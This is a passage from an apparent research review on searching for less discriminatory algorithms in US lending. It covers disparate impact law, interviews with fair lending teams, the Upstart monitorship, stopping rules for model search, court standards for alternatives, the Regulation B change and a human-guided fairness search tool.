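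The law is also unsettled on who has to look for the alternative. After the Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in 1971, several lower courts expected the defendant to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975, the Court described the third step, which puts the task on the plaintiff, and that became the standard approach. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for algorithms, because a rejected applicant has neither the lender's data nor its training code. They want the second step to require proof that the lender searched reasonably for alternatives before deploying the model. Their argument relies on model multiplicity, the fact that many models can be about equally accurate.

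### What lenders do

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US financial institutions test for discrimination. Everyone they interviewed at an institution covered by the lending laws described a team responsible for fair lending. These teams usually rate each model's risk first and most closely examine the models that approve or price loans. They check whether any input is a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic, then test the model's decisions for disparities.

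Practice varied far more once a test had found a disparity. Most participants described "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one input at a time, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity shrinks. A few described building thousands of candidates with different design choices and choosing the fairest one whose performance was within 1% to 2% of the original. One lawyer's firm, however, often did not test models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could defend them as common practice. A former regulator said that several companies accepted no loss of performance.

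Drop-one analysis covers very little of the space that a hyperparameter search does. A model with 30 inputs has 30 drop-one alternatives, all trained with the same settings, and none of them can show whether two inputs together create a disparity. Several participants said the method no longer works for complex models.

Many lenders use basic methods because they take the ban on disparate treatment to mean that race data must stay out of model building, which rules out most methods that add a fairness penalty to training. Black, Bogen and colleagues disagree with this reading but found that it shapes what firms do. Firms often have one team build the models and a second team, with access to demographic data, test them. At some firms, the builders may not see the test results. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it.

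Hyperparameter search raises fewer of these worries than other methods do. Several participants were comfortable using demographic data only to choose among trained models. One engineer's legal department approved a search that used the disparity as a reward to guide changes to features and hyperparameters, because the demographic data was not used in training itself. Lawyers thus share some alignment researchers' preference for selecting on a metric over training on it, but they want to limit legal exposure, while the researchers want the metric to stay informative.

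Some lenders still worry that repeated selection reveals demographic information. One firm gives its modelers an automatic bias estimator that returns a disparity score without revealing anyone's race. The firm limits how often they can run the estimator, because someone who tested 150 model versions could work out demographic information from the scores. The limit also makes the team less likely to choose a model that scored well by chance, but it prevents them from searching over thousands of configurations.

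The disparities are estimates. Outside mortgage lending, institutions generally lack applicants' self-reported race, so many infer it from surname and address. If 20% of the people assigned to each of two groups really belong to the other, and these mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions, the lender would measure a true gap of 0.10 as 0.06. Lenders also tested mainly for race and sex because regulators had seemed satisfied with that, although the law protects other groups too.

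### Who decides inside the company

Fair lending teams advise the business side, which makes the decisions. An engineer told Black, Bogen and colleagues that an executive may reject a fairer model as too expensive if the business accepts the legal risk. The business side also usually decides how much performance to give up for fairness, and participants in the study described these decisions as ad hoc and full of conflict.

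The arguments are often about tiny differences in model performance. Lenders commonly measure a model by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest difference between the cumulative score distributions of people who default and people who repay. One vendor described modelers with a baseline KS of 0.50 who would reject alternatives at 0.49 and 0.48. Another vendor heard modelers call a change of 0.000001 in ROC AUC meaningful. With 1,000 defaulters and 10,000 repayers in the test data, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.009. Comparing two models on the same people reduces the uncertainty, but not nearly enough to make a difference of 0.000001 meaningful.

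Participants also pointed out that the same firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it. A firm that accepts such a loss by putting off retraining has a weak case for refusing a smaller one to reduce a disparity. The two losses differ somewhat, though, because retraining would repair only the first.

Supervision was the main reason firms searched at all. Examiners from agencies such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint, whereas the federal agency for employment discrimination relies almost entirely on complaints. One lawyer said that avoiding an unpleasant examination mattered more than the risk of a lawsuit. The same pressure leads firms to write memos for examiners that list the model's variables, how well it performs and any alternatives they rejected. One engineer said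 that many institutions want a "credible performance" of a search.

These interviews show what kinds of practice exist, but not how common they are. The sample left out smaller institutions and state regulators, and people discussing their own compliance have reason to make it sound better than it is.

### Upstart and the meaning of "equally accurate"

The best-known public test of an LDA search involved Upstart, a company that uses machine learning and nontraditional applicant data to decide on loans. After concerns about discrimination, Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, examine its model. According to Black, Koepke and colleagues, the monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than non-Hispanic white applicants, and that the difference was statistically and practically significant.

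The monitor then looked for alternative models by searching subsets of the model's input features and tuning hyperparameters. Black, Koepke and colleagues write that it searched every possible subset, but 30 features would give about a billion subsets, so the search was probably narrower. They count the search as a success because it found models with a smaller disparity and comparable performance without exploring the rest of the development process.

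The dispute is over what "comparable" means. The monitor used Upstart's own main performance metric, which measures how well the model predicts both default and early repayment. Because any such score is uncertain, the monitor described it as a range, the "Uncertainty Interval". A simple test would be to count a fairer model as equally accurate if its score falls within that range.

Suppose a lender's model has an error of 0.100 on 10,000 applicants, with a 95% interval of about 0.094 to 0.106. A fairer model with an error of 0.105 falls inside that interval, so a supporter of this test can say that the lender has no firm evidence that its own model's true error is lower than 0.105.

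But the lender scored both models on the same applicants. If they disagree on 2% of decisions, the standard error of the difference between them is only about 0.0014, so an extra error of 0.005 is very unlikely to be chance. The lender can fairly say that the alternative will produce about 500 more wrong decisions per 100,000 applicants. The test also depends on the amount of data, so a small lender would have to accept a model that a large lender could refuse. With a million applicants, the interval would be about 0.0994 to 0.1006, and the same alternative would fail.

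Statistics can show whether a loss of accuracy is real, but the law also has to specify how large a real loss a lender must accept. A fixed tolerance of 1% or 2% sets that limit explicitly. An uncertainty interval also sets a limit, but one that depends on the size of the dataset.

### When a lender may stop searching

A lender could always keep searching, since the next model might be fairer, and lenders have complained that nobody has said how much searching is enough. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* treats this as an optimal stopping problem. The lender repeatedly draws models from one randomized training procedure, discards any that do not meet its business needs, and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap. The lender should stop when the expected reduction in the gap from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it.

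That expected reduction is the chance that the next model is better, multiplied by the average improvement if it is. The lender knows neither number, so the method uses upper limits. The improvement cannot exceed the best gap so far, $\hat U_t$, because no gap can fall below zero. The chance of beating the best of $t$ models shrinks as $t$ grows. The lender stops at the first $t$ where

$$\hat U_t\left[1-\left(\frac{t-1}{\alpha}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}\right]<\frac{c}{b}$$

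Here $c$ is the cost of one more model, $b$ is the value of reducing the gap by one unit, and $\alpha$ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. The bound holds for every $t$ at once, so the lender can check it after each model without weakening the guarantee.

Suppose the best gap stays at 0.05, $\alpha$ is 0.05, and another model is worth training only if it is expected to reduce the gap by at least 0.001. The rule stops the search after 452 models. If the lender can justify assuming that models with smaller gaps are rarer than models with larger ones, the average improvement is at most half the current gap, and the search stops after 205 models.

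The real gains may run out much sooner. The researchers trained logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees on samples of 3,000 records from a census employment dataset, New York mortgage applications and Adult. They trained 5,000 models for each sample. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average, and in several cases the gains were extremely small after fewer than ten models. The stopping rule usually led to tens more models than a lender with perfect knowledge would have needed, and the excess was larger on the mortgage data.

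The extra training cost little. The researchers estimate that renting computers to train about four million models would have cost $165. Real lenders have hundreds of thousands or millions of records and far more features, so each model costs more to train. Larger datasets also tend to produce models that differ less, which could make further retraining less useful. The researchers present their results as an illustration of the method, and a court could not apply the figure of 60 as a standard for every lender.

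The guarantee also covers only the procedure that the lender chose. If the lender retrains one architecture with different random seeds, it may soon be able to certify under the rule that more seeds are pointless, although a different set of features could cut the gap in half. The guarantee covers random search over hyperparameters if the lender fixes the distribution in advance, but it does not cover Bayesian optimization. The interviewed firms that build thousands of candidates may therefore have good reason to build more than 60 if those candidates reflect different design choices.

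The rule also needs a value for $b$, which no statistical method can supply. A lender that puts almost no value on a smaller gap can stop searching almost immediately. But a court could see where the search stopped and infer how little the lender valued further reductions in the gap.

### Why numbers alone cannot define an LDA

A court cannot reliably pick the better of the two models by comparing their accuracy and disparity, as Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* A plaintiff has access to the lender's development data, which records who repaid, and may obtain data on later applicants. If no two applicants are identical, the plaintiff can write a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the first dataset and everyone in the second. The rule has perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but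 it is useless for new applicants.

A court would reject that rule, but there is no sharp line between it and an ordinary model that has memorized its data. Developers normally detect memorization by testing on held-out data, but in court no data is held out, because the plaintiff has already seen it. New data would help only slowly, because repayment can take years to observe and the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

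Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to judge how the proposed model will probably perform in the future. They define an LDA as a model that one can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller disparity. Whether that expectation is reasonable is a matter of judgment. If both models are logistic regressions, a comparison on representative data is usually enough. But if the lender used logistic regression because it had little data, and the plaintiff offers a large neural network, better scores on the existing data are much weaker evidence.

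The court also has to choose which data to use. Suppose a lender picked arbitrarily between two models that looked the same in development, and data from later applicants then showed that the other model would have been fairer. If the aim is to decide whether the lender did something wrong, Laufer and colleagues would use only the data it had at the time. Otherwise a plaintiff could pick whichever model happened to look better afterward, which is a form of D-hacking that companies can also practice. If the aim is to choose the best model from now on, the later data should count too.

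They also tested two defenses that a lender might raise. The first is that reducing disparity must reduce accuracy. In the first lending example, 80 of 100 people in group a and 50 of 100 in group b would repay. A lender with perfect foresight could equalize approval rates by rejecting 30 good payers in group a, and 85% of its decisions would still be correct. The lender's actual model was right only 72.5% of the time, so it was possible to remove the disparity without losing accuracy. The defense therefore works only for models that are already extremely accurate. However, there may be no model trained on the available data that could make those better decisions.

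The second defense is that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that this is true in general, but that a lender with full information can efficiently get as close to the optimum as it likes. If the law requires a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) to be better by a meaningful margin, the difficulty of finding the exact optimum is not a valid defense.

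They tested a simple search by repeatedly training 100 versions of a model, choosing the one with the smallest gap on evaluation data, and comparing it on test data with the average of the 100. The table gives the results on the Adult dataset. Utility is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

| Model | What varied | Change in gap | Change in utility | Chosen model had the smallest test gap |
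|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | training sample | −0.045 | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression | training sample | −0.017 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest | training sample | −0.010 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest | random seed | −0.006 | +0.013 | 30% |

Every search reduced the gap on Adult, and the random forest also became slightly more useful. On German Credit, which is much smaller and had little disparity at the start, none of the reductions was statistically significant. The chosen model had the smallest test gap 0.4% to 1.8% of the time, about as often as a model picked at random from 100 would.

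The last column matters for the legal duty that Black, Koepke and colleagues propose. They suggest that a fairer model that a company found and rejected might count as evidence against it. But with the random forests, a lender that searched honestly and chose the best-looking model usually rejected one that turned out to be fairer. If courts penalized lenders for this, lenders would have a reason to search less or keep worse records. Courts could avoid this by asking only whether the rejected model looked fairer at the time of the choice.

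### Searching across model families

Some lenders may find even a modest hyperparameter search too demanding. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) suggests first comparing a few types of model, which it calls a horizontal search. A vertical search then tunes the hyperparameters within one type. Most of the researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group.

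One lending study trained five types of model on 2021 mortgage records and compared their results for Black and non-Hispanic white applicants. The equal opportunity gap was 5 percentage points for a nearest-neighbor model, 6 for logistic regression, 11 for a decision tree, 14 for naive Bayes and 24 for a random forest. The random forest also had the highest median accuracy, just above 67%. Without race as an input, it produced the largest expected loan value but denied more Black applicants than most of the alternatives.

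The models predicted past denials, so the equal opportunity gap compares groups by how often a model reproduced lenders' denials, not by how often it approved people who would repay. The analysis assumed that every approved loan had been repaid and every denied one would have defaulted, which treats past discrimination as correct judgment. The paper also reports the same values for equalized odds as for equal opportunity in every row, although its own formula gives 33.5 points for the random forest, not 24.

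Samad and colleagues used fixed settings for each type of model, so differences between types may partly reflect how well those settings suited the data. A shallower random forest might have had a much smaller gap, since regularization often reduces gaps. Comparing types this way still works as a first step that takes little compute. In a hyperparameter search, the type of model is one more setting, and Fairband already searched over several types at once.

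Some types of model also denied fewer Black applicants when race was an input. A lender could hardly use that result, because basing decisions on race is disparate treatment, which the law forbids.

### The change to Regulation B

The CFPB applies ECOA through Regulation B. After the interviews ended, but before Black, Bogen and colleagues published their study in June 2026, the CFPB finalized a rule that removed disparate impact liability from Regulation B. The agency had already weakened its supervision, announcing in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases on statistical evidence alone. An executive order from the Trump administration had also suggested that disparate impact liability violates the Constitution.

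The rule changes the agency's position but not the statute. As Black, Bogen and colleagues note, the rule does not settle whether ECOA itself prohibits disparate impact, and courts have consistently found that ECOA does. Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, and borrowers can still sue under both laws. States can set their own expectations. Laufer and colleagues cite January 2025 guidance from New Jersey's attorney general among the official statements that tell firms to look for less discriminatory alternatives.

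The practical effect may be larger than the legal one. Lenders told the interviewers that they searched for alternatives because examiners expected it, and that lawsuits worried them less. If examiners stop asking, most of the remaining pressure will come from plaintiffs, who usually have to prove that an alternative exists and rarely have the data to do so. No study has yet measured whether lenders are searching less. Some may continue, since a later administration could restore the old rule and examine models built in the meantime.

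### Tools that leave the choice to people

*HAMLET4Fairness* (Giovanelli, Pisano and Calegari, 2026) describes a tool meant to build human decisions into the search itself. It starts with written rules in which domain experts and data scientists name the performance metric, the fairness metric, the acceptable range for each and the groups to protect, including combinations such as Black women. They can also require or forbid pipeline steps, for instance to rule out a data transformation that is unlawful in their field.

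The tool draws a graph of the rules and the pipelines they exclude. If two rules conflict and nobody has given one priority, it applies neither and leaves both options open. It then searches the permitted pipelines with ParEGO and returns a Pareto front. Afterward it looks for patterns in the results, such as a processing step that appears in most of the unfair pipelines, and proposes new rules for people to accept, change or reject before the next round.

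The table compares who makes each choice in this tool, in three other methods and in a lender's LDA search.

| Method | Fairness metric | Limit or weight | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBO | developer | developer, before the search | most accurate model within the limit |
| Fairband, automatic weight | developer | algorithm | highest weighted score |
| ManyFairHPO | developer, several at once | people, after seeing the conflicts | people |
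| HAMLET4Fairness | experts and data scientists | the same people, revised between rounds | people, from the front |
| LDA search at a lender | mostly law and regulators | business side of the firm | business side, advised by the fair lending team |

Giovanelli and colleagues tested the tool on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS, giving each method an hour to search. At least one version of the tool matched or beat an unguided search on hypervolume. Starting with expert rules helped most in the first ten minutes, and on Adult and COMPAS the best results came from combining those rules with ones the tool proposed.

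However, no person judged the proposed rules in these tests. The program accepted any rule that passed a threshold of 0.6 on the chosen metrics and on how often the pattern occurred. The results therefore show that good rules speed up a search, but not that people choose better trade-offs with the tool. In one of the paper's examples, the search finds that a certain order of steps leads to poor treatment of Black women, and the data scientist then prioritizes the rule that requires that order. This may be a slip in the text, but the tool would not prevent a user from making that choice.

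HAMLET4Fairness assumes that model builders can see the model's results for each group, but at many lenders a firewall keeps those results from them. The executives who choose the final model may see only a memo about the alternatives. A Pareto front would help these executives only if the fair lending team could show them all of it, with the approvals gained and the money lost at each point.
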